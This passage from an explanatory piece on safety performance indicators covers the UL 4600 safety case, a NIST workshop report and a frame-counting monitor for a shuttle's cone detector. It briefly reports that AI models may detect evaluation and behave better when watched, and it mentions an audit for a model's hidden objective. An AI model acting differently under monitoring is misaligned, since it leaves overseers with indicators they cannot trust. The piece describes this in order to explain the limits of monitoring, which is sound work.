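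These are opinions, and the report presents them as such. NIST staff took notes without recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by topic. The report's own measurements are mainly counts of statements and papers on each topic. Statements about how people interact with AI systems, for example, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the excerpts from the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored, but the difference could also reflect who attended. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers. The report therefore can't show what share of organisations lack thresholds, or how much harm results.

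Some of the reviewed papers do contain measured results. In one experiment, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. This supports the complaint about visibility, but it was a single pre-deployment test with a few teams. Relatedly, a review by Naveed and colleagues found that research often overlooked the challenges practitioners face, and that automated monitoring tools users could adapt were scarce.

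Attendees also named Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. The shuttle operator would show the streetlight effect if it monitored only what the detector's log already contains. Unlike camera lenses, advanced AI models may also detect that they are being evaluated, and Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models did so. If a model behaved better whenever it detected monitoring, its indicators would look best when someone was checking them.

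### What indicators are for

Under UL 4600, indicators have a more modest purpose than proving that a system is safe. Many of these objections would be fatal to such a proof, but they matter less for this purpose. Ratiu and colleagues describe SPIs as a way to collect counter-evidence, meaning observations that show a claim in the safety case to be wrong. An incomplete set can do this. When the shuttles' camera misses crossed their ceiling, the operator found the dirty lenses, the changed cleaning schedule and a safety case that did nothing to prevent the change. Those discoveries were worth making even if the other eight indicators were useless. Revealing even half of the serious faults before anyone is hurt is a large benefit, provided that the operator doesn't relax its other precautions because it has indicators.

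Herd and Heinemann build the difference between a breach and a clean record into their calculations. Their monitor divides the cone detector's video into windows of ten frames and counts the frames with a violation. It then divides its opinion about the indicator into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r good frames and s violations, the values are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

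Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty of 0.17 each. The method then updates confidence in the safety claim. Good windows raise it gradually, while a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. In a simulation, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly.

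The same example shows how a clean record can mislead. A frame counts as a violation only if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. In testing, the detector missed 4.3% of cones. If it began to miss two out of every five cones in every frame, no frame would count as a violation, and confidence in the detector would rise. Frames without cones also count as good, so an hour on a road with no cones would strengthen the claim that the detector finds them. An operator could fix this by counting only frames that contain cones. Herd and Heinemann offer the example as a demonstration and acknowledge that real thresholds would need extensive tuning.

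An operator should therefore work out which faults would have caused a breach before treating a record without breaches as evidence. Finding fewer than 60 misses in 1,000 night crossings is good evidence that the lenses are not badly hazed, because badly hazed lenses would have caused about 100. But only about two of those 1,000 people would have been in wheelchairs, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the shuttles detect wheelchair users.
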